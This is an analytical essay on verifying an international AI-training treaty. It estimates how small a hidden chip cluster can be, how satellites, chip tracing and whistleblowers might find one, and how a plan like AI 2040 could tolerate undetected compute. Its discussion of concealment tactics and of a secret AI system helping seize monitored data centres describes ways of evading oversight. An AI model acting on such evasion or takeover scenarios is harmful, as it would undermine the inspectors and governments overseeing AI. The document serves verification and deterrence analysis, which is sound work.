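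The monitoring threshold protects the limit on further training of existing models even less. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about six months by the slower estimate and in 73 days by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Someone who started from a downloaded model could therefore break the treaty within a year using a cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored.

The formula also assumes that every chip works for the whole period, and it leaves out failed attempts and preliminary experiments, so a real project would probably need more chips or more time. But a cheater with newer chips would need fewer, since about 140 of Nvidia's B200s have the same rated computing power as 320 H100s.

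It also assumes that the chips can work together efficiently. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the pessimistic case, in which developers will be able to spread a large run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. In that case, even 320,000 chips wouldn't have to occupy one conspicuous site.

### Better algorithms, smaller clusters

A FLOP limit is an indirect limit on what models can do, so a fixed limit allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If a developer can train an equally capable model with a third of the operations, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allows a model that used to take 3 × 10²⁴. To keep prohibiting the same models, the parties have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³, which reduces the size of the hidden cluster that inspectors must rule out from 320 H100s to about 107.

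Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year, which they take from a study of past progress in language models by Ho and colleagues (2024). With an improvement of *r* times a year, the number of chips after *t* years is

chips after *t* years = chips today / *r*^*t*

The next table shows what happens to the 90-day clusters after three years at three different rates. Only the threefold rate is an estimate. The other two are included to show how much the answer depends on the rate.

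| Limit today | Cluster today | After 3 years at 2× a year | At 3× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 H100s | 40 | 12 | 3 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 H100s | 400 | 120 | 26 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 H100s | 40,000 | 12,000 | 2,600 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, then in less than three years a cluster below the 16-chip line could do in 90 days what takes 320 H100s today. Even the most permissive limit in the table would require inspectors to look for clusters of about 12,000 chips.

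How fast algorithms will improve under an agreement is uncertain, and writers on verification make different assumptions. Harack and colleagues allow for rapid progress so that their proposals would survive it, but they don't forecast a particular rate. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the pace open and say that it determines how long current enforcement methods will remain useful. Scher and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the average rate. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar invention would immediately reduce the 320-chip cluster to 44 chips, perhaps before inspectors knew about the invention.

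The historical rate also comes from a period when researchers could publish freely and test ideas on ever larger clusters. A treaty might slow progress by limiting those tests. Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on that, so their draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. In an emergency, the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. Keeping them lower after that would require the governing council's approval.

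Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement can block a given capability indefinitely. They would use verification to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities spread to people with fewer chips. If the defences needed more time, states could restrict chip production and perhaps the experiments on algorithms that use the most computing power. Scher and colleagues think relying on defences alone is too risky, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than protection against them.

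Restricting research would slow the fall in thresholds, but inspectors would then have to verify that restriction too. Baker and colleagues point out that algorithms take up very little physical space, which makes them harder to account for than chips. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and checking monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. That is few enough to make interviews possible, but a small group with a promising idea could still do much of its early work on a cluster that inspectors would never visit.

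## How small a hidden cluster can be found?

A cheat running a cluster for 90 days needs about 320,000 H100s to break a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but only about 320 to break a ban on runs above 10²⁴. The best public evidence suggests that outsiders can find a site with about 10,000 H100s if its owner isn't trying to hide it. Being able to find sites of that size would be enough to check compliance with the first ban but not the second.

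Inspectors can search for buildings that contain chips, or they can use sales records to trace chips from the factories. They will probably need to do both, because a search for buildings gives a location but misses small sites, while sales records can cover small purchases as well as large ones but may not lead to a building.

### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten considered sites of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents. Their analysis relies mainly on cooling equipment, because chips turn electricity into heat that the owner has to remove.

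A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues consider larger sites hard to hide because of the space and power they need, and many are already publicly known.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch, but they need tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd.

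A site with 1,000 chips more often uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes that stand on the roof or next to the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with nothing on the outside to distinguish it, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Inspectors can look for these signs by satellite without anyone's permission. Aircraft and drones give sharper pictures from more angles, but they too show only the outside, and a state can keep them out of its airspace. Electricity records could reveal a large, steady load, but inspectors would need the utility's cooperation, and many factories and hospitals have steady loads too.

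Recognising a building as a data centre doesn't establish that it contains AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because it leaves out some company-owned and Chinese sites. If one team could inspect 100 sites a year, visiting all those above 10 megawatts would take 3 to 13 team-years, and all those above 0.1 megawatts 100 to 300. An international agency could manage that, but the inspections would only cover known data centres, which might not include a hidden one.

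### The test behind the 10,000 figure

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from Joshua Clymer's (2025) test of a program called Data Center Classifier. In the test, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are undetectable. A program that recognised half of them would miss all four about 6% of the time. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts (about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), so the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range.

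Koopmanschap and Barten don't state how many larger sites the test included, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If a program recognises all *n* sites in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That would be 10% for 30 sites and 1% for 300.

They don't give a rate of false alarms either. That rate especially matters in a search of a whole country, because almost none of the buildings will contain a hidden cluster. In a country with 5 million buildings, one false alarm per thousand would leave inspectors with 5,000 sites to investigate needlessly, so the program could perform perfectly on pictures of known data centres and still be a poor search tool.

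Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure is based on a single open study. They take the study as evidence that sites of this size can be detected, but not as evidence that smaller ones can't be. They also note that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

Scher and colleagues give a similar figure. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their estimates are useful as a second opinion, but they present them as judgements and don't report a detection test, so the estimates add little to the evidence from Clymer's program.

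Epoch AI's attempt to map large data centres shows how such a search works in practice. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images. When the images aren't enough, they search for documents such as permits, which often give a more precise address. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites by August 2026. Most owners of large data centres have no reason to conceal them, so finding these sites is only weak evidence that the same methods would find one a government wanted to hide.

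### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, probably too little to make it stand out, and several such sites could contribute to one training run.

The best public figures on where chips have gone come from Epoch. Koopmanschap and Barten report three of its counts:

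| Epoch's count | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide total | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Located at an identified site | About 3 million | 15% |

They describe these as numbers of chips, but Epoch's ownership data measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The share with a known location is low partly because Epoch looked only for large facilities. An inspector who knows the owner can still ask the company where its chips are and then check.

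"Traced" has a weaker meaning here than it would in a chip registry, because Epoch estimates total sales and divides them among owners instead of following serial numbers. The sales estimates come from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports. For Nvidia's largest customers, Epoch AI (2026) relies on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending. It assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. A 1% error in the traced amount would be 157,000 H100-equivalents, about half the size of the cluster that a ban above 10²⁷ FLOP has to rule out.

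Whether a chip is hidden depends on what its owner declares, not on whether Epoch AI has traced it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers, so a university that bought 500 H100s and announced the purchase could still be counted under "other". No international agreement has yet required anyone to declare chips, so no one can tell from the public figures how many a party would leave out.

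Bookkeeping corrections can also change the estimate of untraced computing power. In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) discovered that it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" group. The correction removed about a million H100-equivalents, enough for three clusters of 320,000 H100s, from that group and from the world total.

A chip can be hidden even when its owner is known. A company known to own a million chips could still keep 5,000 of them in an undeclared building. The owner's name also doesn't show who is using a chip, since most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

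Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a cluster that large would require one party to have collected every unaccounted-for chip in the world. It may also loosen over time, because if researchers keep tracing the same share of a growing stock, the amount they can't trace will grow too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch's earlier total in January 2026.

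Governments could do much better than Epoch, because they can demand records that the public never sees. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, server builders and distributors, and comparing them with the clusters that owners declare. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the same records. Scher and colleagues argue that even a secret government programme probably bought its chips from a seller whose records show the sale. This argument is weaker for chips that a state makes at home, because the state may control the records too.

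### Chips smuggled to China

Smuggling is the best-documented way that AI chips have dropped out of ordinary sales records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's, and it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

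One half of the estimate uses evidence of diversion, meaning chips that left the legal supply chain. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged scheme involving Super Micro's servers (about 141,000) and the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under scrutiny in Washington (about 111,000), make up nearly 90% of this amount. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Comparing sales with inventories can reveal a gap like this one, of about 50,000 chips, but not where the missing chips are or whether they reached China.

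Courts haven't ruled on most of these allegations, so Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated ones. It then increased the total to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators detect about 25% of diverted computing power. That assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, which by itself could change the estimate eightfold. The median estimate from the diversion evidence is 530,000.

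The other half uses evidence of resale inside China. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in 2024, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Epoch considers such extremes unlikely, but the wide range between them makes the resale estimate very uncertain. The estimate has a median of 700,000 chips and a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

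Every smuggled chip must leave the legal supply chain and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give similar totals, and they do. Both rely on press reports and include some of the same cases, however, which makes their agreement somewhat less impressive. Epoch averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to diversion, which narrowed the interval. If the same gaps in reporting affect both methods, the real uncertainty is larger than that interval.

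Other estimates aren't fully independent either. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also used parts of the think tank's model. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s, which covers most of Epoch's range.

The Chinese government may already know where many of the chips smuggled into China are, since selling them isn't illegal there, and it could declare them if it signed a treaty. If it left them out of its declaration, other countries would have trouble detecting the omission using sales records that end with a front company in Malaysia or Singapore.

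The total also doesn't show whether anyone has a large cluster of smuggled chips. If 660,000 H100s worked together for 90 days, they could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the most permissive treaty limit. But many of the chips went to separate buyers. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Orders of these sizes would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but 2,000 H100s could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days.

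### Which treaty limits outsiders could check

The table shows how much computing a site of each size could do at 40% utilisation, and the chance of finding the site. The last column assumes that the owner makes no effort to hide it.

| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | FLOP in a year | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Yes |
| 10,000 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Probably |
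| 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| 100 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Probably not from outside |

Satellite search can detect a violation of a 10²⁷ FLOP limit if the violator needs to finish quickly at one site, because the necessary cluster of 320,000 H100s is 32 times as large as the smallest that outsiders can probably find. It can't reliably detect a violation of a 10²⁵ FLOP limit, because a site with slightly fewer than 10,000 H100s could reach that total in about a month. The same site could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. So for limits below about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors need good evidence from sales records or from people who know about the site, in addition to satellites.

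Tracing alone could rule out a hidden cluster only by accounting for almost every chip. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, at most 1.6% could remain unexplained to rule out a cluster of 320,000, and at most 0.0016% to rule out one of 320. The public record leaves 22% without a named owner. Even with full access to sales records, honest mistakes about broken and resold chips could easily exceed 0.0016%.

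Spreading a run over several sites helps the violator less than the table might suggest. Someone who wanted 320,000 H100s but kept every site below 10,000 would need at least 33 sites. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have an 82% chance of finding at least one. That chance would be lower if all the sites escaped notice for the same reason. Spreading works much better for smaller runs, since 3,200 H100s would fit in four sites of 800.

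Scher and colleagues recognise that their own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP requires more than satellites. Their ratings of detection methods for international inspections are also expert judgements. They rate satellite and aerial images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, only somewhat useful at 1,000, and of no use at 100. They rate supply-chain records and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16, the size at which their treaty requires owners to declare a cluster.

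Under Scher and colleagues' ambitious timetable, authorities would register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the agreement's first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. By the proposal's own figures, a cluster of 10,000 would need 1.2 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and clusters of 1,000, 100 and 16 would need 11.7 days, 117 days and two years. Even if authorities met every deadline, a forbidden run that began on the first day could reach the limit before they registered the cluster, unless the cluster was near the bottom of its size range. A cluster of 5,000 would reach the limit in about 2.3 days, but authorities would have until day 10 to register it.

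Honest owners could help the authorities meet the deadlines by reporting their clusters. If owners hid them, inspectors would have only ten days to find sites of 1,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues don't know how well a search would work at that size. The timetable also does little to protect the treaty's lower limit on further training of existing models. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about 12 days, nearly three months before it had to be registered.

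Progress in hardware will make the search harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' computing per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If satellites still can't detect sites smaller than 10 megawatts, the smallest detectable cluster will grow from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 in three years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, a 10-megawatt site will then be able to do the equivalent of about 110 times as much training as today. Inspectors would need to recognise much smaller buildings to maintain the same assurance.

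All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They say they haven't studied concealment in depth. A site of 100,000 H100s could pass even the limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in about nine and a half months. Against a determined government, satellite search alone may therefore not be enough for any of the proposed training limits, unless it finds the site within a few months.

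Former and current employees may be better sources of evidence in that case, but their usefulness also depends on the size of the site. If each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of exposure, while one known to 10 people has a 10% chance.

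## How much hidden compute could an agreement tolerate?

No search can rule out every hidden chip, so an agreement has to tolerate some. Under a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a few hidden chips may not be a serious problem, because a state that hid 5,000 H100s would need about 16 years to reach the limit. The parties could therefore accept a weaker guarantee than "no hidden chips".

The parties to an agreement might ask for assurance that the hidden stock of compute, *H*, is below *S*, the smallest stock that could do serious harm. This is still an upper bound on *H*, but a looser one.

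Or they might ask for assurance that inspectors would catch a cheat with some probability *p*, such as 90%. That puts no limit on *H*, because one cheat in ten would still escape, perhaps with a very large cluster.

A more demanding version is that inspectors would catch the cheat in time. Suppose they take a time *D* to discover a hidden cluster, the other parties take *R* to agree on a response and carry it out, and the cheat needs *T* to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. The guarantee holds if

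*D* + *R* < *T*

If a secret data centre produces a forbidden model within two years, an employee who reports the site after five exposes the violation too late to prevent it.

### What nuclear inspectors settle for

The IAEA has figures for both quantity and time. Its safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

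The agency's timeliness goals depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into parts for a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

These goals are harder to meet at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts are accurate to 1%, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Compute accounting has a similar problem, since the same percentage error covers more chips in a larger fleet.

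The goals helped even less with sites inspectors didn't know about. Mauricio Baker reviews this record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Iraq had accepted comprehensive safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret uranium enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

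In response, the IAEA sought wider powers, mainly through the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit places outside the declared sites. But states can choose whether to accept it, and Iran had not yet signed when an exile group exposed its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002.

American officials used a more forgiving standard for the Soviet Union. In 1988 Paul Nitze, Ronald Reagan's adviser on arms control, told senators that verification of a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the Soviet Union the benefit of it. The treaty banned the missiles completely, so a single hidden one would have broken it. But each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few extra missiles would have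 made little difference to the balance between them.

### Why 8 kg has no equivalent in chips

Because algorithms improve, a stock of chips that was harmless when the parties signed could become dangerous without growing. By contrast, the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, which doesn't change from year to year.

A hidden cluster performs more operations every day, so how large a cluster an agreement can tolerate depends on how soon inspectors would find it. A treaty on chips therefore has to set its quantity limit and its detection deadline together. The IAEA can set the quantity first and the deadline afterwards, because eight kilograms of plutonium stays eight kilograms however long it is hidden.

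Nuclear work also leaves traces. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium long after the equipment has gone, whereas chips that have been removed from a building leave no comparable residue of what they computed. But only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, while many countries have uranium in the ground. That makes it easier to cut off a hidden project's supply of new chips, though not to find the chips it already has.

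Nitze's standard applies to computing power better than the 8 kg threshold does, because it depends on how a violation would change the balance between the parties. But it worked for missiles partly because a few extra ones gave neither side a decisive advantage. If a hidden cluster could produce an AI system that quickly improves itself, that one system might be enough to upset the balance.

### A plan that tolerates half a million hidden chips

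*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. This nonprofit research group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario about an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. The new proposal would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It presents its recommendations as a story in which the United States makes good decisions and its rivals act in their own interests.

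Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, summarises the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as able as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

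The plan doesn't depend on finding every chip. Alexander reports an estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Epoch AI has traced 78% using only public information. According to an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

One branch of the scenario follows a secret Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million at the time. That is still a large stock, though somewhat smaller than the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China through 2025. It could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days, which would exceed even the most permissive treaty limit discussed earlier. Plan A can tolerate a hidden project of this size because it aims instead to stop a secret project from overtaking the monitored ones.

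Alexander writes that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. One reader took the Chinese branch to mean that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. A member of the AI Futures Project replied with an explanation of the slow pace and didn't dispute the dates.

These dates are outputs of a model, and they depend on several assumptions:

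- In the supplement on covert projects, the authors assume that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips one year before the deal.
- Auditors in the chip factories send all new chips to monitored sites, so the secret project can't easily replace or add to its stock.
- Monitoring of the legal AI systems makes it very hard for the project to use them for its own research.
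- Progress in AI depends heavily on computing power.

The size of the hidden stock is uncertain. For how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, the supplement gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4%. Out of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. A reader put the authors' median at 1.5 million, and one of the authors replied that this was before accounting for detection. The 500,000 in the story is therefore towards the low end of what they think China could divert.

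Alexander's figure is also ambiguous. He applies the 98.5% to existing chips in one place and to China's chips in another. The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100-equivalents if he means the world's chips, but far fewer if he means China's.

### What the decade depends on

The same reader asked why a secret project would take more than ten years to do what open competition would have done in one. In the authors' scenario, if there is no deal, superintelligence arrives in 2031, about a year after the pause would have begun. The reply was that the secret project has far less computing power. Under open competition, roughly half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the project has.

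If research slowed in proportion to the cut in computing power, one year's work would take 200 years. The model's estimate is about 14 years, so it must already allow for better algorithms, a less than proportional slowdown, or both. The balance between the two matters a great deal because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak from the monitored projects.

A simple calculation shows how sensitive the decade is to leaks. Suppose algorithms make each chip *r* times as productive every year and the secret project learns all of them. It can then do as much as 100 million chips could at the start of the deal after *t* years, where

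*t* = ln(100 million / *H*) / ln *r*

The table gives *t* for three hidden stocks and three rates. The model behind it isn't from the paper. A project willing to wait might build a dangerous system before it had caught up in this sense.

| Hidden stock | Share of 200 million | At 1.2× a year | At 1.5× | At 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 29 years | 13 | 4.8 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 23 years | 10 | 3.8 |
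| 3 million | 1.5% | 19 years | 8.6 | 3.2 |

The leak rate matters more than the size of the hidden stock. Having six times as many hidden chips shortens the wait by about a third. Raising the leak rate from 1.2× to 3× a year, the pace of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues estimated for past language models, shortens it by more than four-fifths. An agreement that tolerates a hidden stock for ten years therefore depends mainly on algorithmic progress staying slow or secret, and only secondarily on a good search for chips.

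The authors know this, which is why they want AI to progress mainly by adding monitored chips. They would have regulators steer companies away from new architectures, which anyone can copy, and towards improvements that are hard to transfer, such as algorithms that work only at very large scale. But they would also make companies publish their research, which they expect to discourage investment in new algorithms because competitors could use the results immediately.

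Readers found this the least convincing part. One reader argued in the AI Futures Project's discussion that researchers are happy to publish and that most advances in AI spread because people shared them freely. Another reader said that one of the plan's authors has since accepted on a podcast that most of the slowing has to come from regulation, because transparency alone won't achieve it.

Regulation may not slow progress enough either. A sceptical reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset. American regulators, with 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, take months to notice that the company's model has become smarter, and by then others have copied the technique. He doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two. If progress was previously threefold a year, halving the pace would make it about 1.7-fold,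 and 500,000 hidden chips would catch up in just under ten years if everything leaked. That is close to the plan's decade and leaves no margin for a larger hidden stock.

A sudden breakthrough would do more damage than a steady leak. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a survey of objections, a reader asked whether the model allows for a secret project that rushes to build a brain-like design. The reply, apparently from one of the plan's authors, was that large architectural advances that work with little computing power have been rare, and that people have long tried brain-like designs without success. That record is reasonable evidence about an ordinary year, but weaker evidence about a decade in which millions of expert-level AI systems are available for research, even if monitors try to keep them away from this kind of research.

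Alexander accepts that the arrangement will work only for a limited time. He writes that once someone can train a dangerous system on a university department's hardware, parties that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

### When everyone else has stopped

The hidden project in Plan A competes with monitored projects that keep advancing. If the monitored stock doubled every year for five years, the hidden share would fall from 0.25% to less than 0.01%. The hidden project might still produce a better model than it had before, but other countries would also have better models and could use them for defence.

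In a full shutdown, called Plan S, AI development stops everywhere except in secret projects. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. Under Plan S, the same project might make algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research, while negotiations over how to restart drag on. So a stricter rule can reduce the amount of hidden compute that an agreement can tolerate, even though it permits less use of declared chips.

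The reader he was answering drew the opposite conclusion. He proposed a shutdown in which governments also destroy the chip factories and their equipment. A secret project would have a clever AI system but no large stock of chips to run it on and no robot industry to put it to work. If it tried to build either, other countries would notice and probably bomb it. In Plan A, by contrast, a secret system could help its owner seize some of the monitored data centres. Seizing 2% of the 200 million H100-equivalents would give the owner 4 million, eight times the hidden stock.

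Mowshowitz reports a similar worry from Tom Davidson, who calls the monitored chips "dry tinder". The proposed answer is to place data centres where each side could destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. That might deter a government from seizing them openly, but only if the other government notices and is willing to attack.

The two sides are partly describing different dangers. If the world has many monitored chips, a secret project is less likely to get ahead in research, but one that does get ahead has more chips to seize. Which effect is larger depends on whether the secret AI system could be decisive with only the chips it already has, and the author who discussed the comparison said the answer wasn't obvious.

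The same reader also thought most AI chips fail after about five years, which would shrink a hidden stock that nobody could replenish. The evidence for this is mixed. Operators at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier replaced about 0.45% of their chips a year, and at that rate a stock of 500,000 would lose only about 22,000 in ten years. Heavier use might wear chips out faster, but an agreement shouldn't rely on that without better data.

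### Would anyone notice, and then act?

The longer a hidden project takes, the less effective inspectors need to be in any one year, because the project has to stay secret until it finishes. If there were a 20% chance each year that someone exposed it, a project would have a 96% chance of staying secret for 58 days, long enough to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only an 11% chance of staying secret for ten years.

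The apparent author who replied under Mowshowitz's survey estimated a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would match top human experts by 2040 without being detected. He assumed the project had about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. This best guess from the authors' model combines the chance of staying hidden with the chance of succeeding. The remaining 90% includes projects that stay hidden but fail, so the chance of catching a cheat is lower than 90%.

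The authors also expect detection to improve. One wrote that by 2040 the parties would be very confident that no secret project existed, thanks to new technology such as reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect AI systems without exposing private data. Elsewhere in the AI Futures Project's discussion, an author said that the plan's merits didn't particularly depend on the lie detectors, and gave them a two-thirds chance of existing at that level of AI. Without them, the authors still think inspectors would very likely find a project of this size, but they are less sure. At today's efficiency, 500,000 H100s would draw about 500 megawatts, which supports the authors' view if the chips are in one place and the owner doesn't conceal the site well.

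Detection is useful only if somebody responds, and the plan is less complete on the response. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how governments would see all use of computing power but contains no decision procedures. In terms of the inequality above, the plan develops *D* and *T* much more than *R*. Suppose inspectors find a suspicious building in the third year of a five-year hidden project. China denies that it contains AI chips, Washington wants sanctions, and other members want another inspection. If they argue for two years, the project finishes before anyone acts.

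In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman sees a deeper weakness, arguing that a scenario can't test a policy if it simply assumes the political change the policy needs. The plan's authors give it between a 3% and a 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Mowshowitz replies to objections like Friedman's that agreements often look impossible until a crisis makes them attractive, as several emergency policies did during the Covid pandemic.

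That reply may explain how a deal could begin, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long the deal would last. By the paper's estimates, the deal is about five times as likely to fail by 2040 as a secret project is to match top experts undetected. Better searches for hidden chips would reduce the risk of such a project succeeding. They might also make the deal a little less likely to fail, since suspicion of cheating is one of the things that could end it.

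### When the risk of discovery deters

A government that expects inspectors to catch it may never build the cluster. Suppose it gains *G* if it cheats unseen and loses *L* if someone catches it. With a detection probability of *p*, its expected return from cheating is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

which is negative when

*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of detecting it. If the gain is three times the loss, they need more than 75%.

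No single method may be that good. Wasil and colleagues describe ten, none of them foolproof, and recommend using several together so that one covers the gaps in another. Three independent checks that each have a 40% chance of finding a hidden cluster have a combined chance of

1 − 0.6³ = 78%

This is enough to deter a state whose gain is three times its loss. The next table shows how many such checks would deter a state with a larger gain.

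| Gain compared with loss | Detection probability needed | Independent 40% checks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 2 |
| 3 times | 75% | 3 |
| 10 times | 91% | 5 |
| 100 times | 99% | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% | 14 |

Real checks are unlikely to be independent. Wasil and colleagues sort their methods into those a country can use on its own, such as satellites, those that need access to the other country, and those that need special hardware. A government that refuses access blocks every method that depends on it. If a government also puts its cluster underground, runs it on a private power supply and staffs it with loyal officers, then satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers all become less useful.

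Suppose half of all secret projects are careless and half are careful, and each of three checks finds 80% of the careless ones and none of the careful ones. Each check then finds 40% of all projects, but the three together find just under 50%. The deterrent is weaker than a 50% chance of detection would be, because a government planning a careful project knows it is careful and may expect no risk of being caught.

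A slow or timid response weakens the deterrent just as a poor search does. If the other parties act on only half the violations they detect, and a cheat otherwise keeps its gain, a 78% chance of detection deters no better than a 39% chance would if they always responded. Discovery also deters less if it comes after the cheat has already won.

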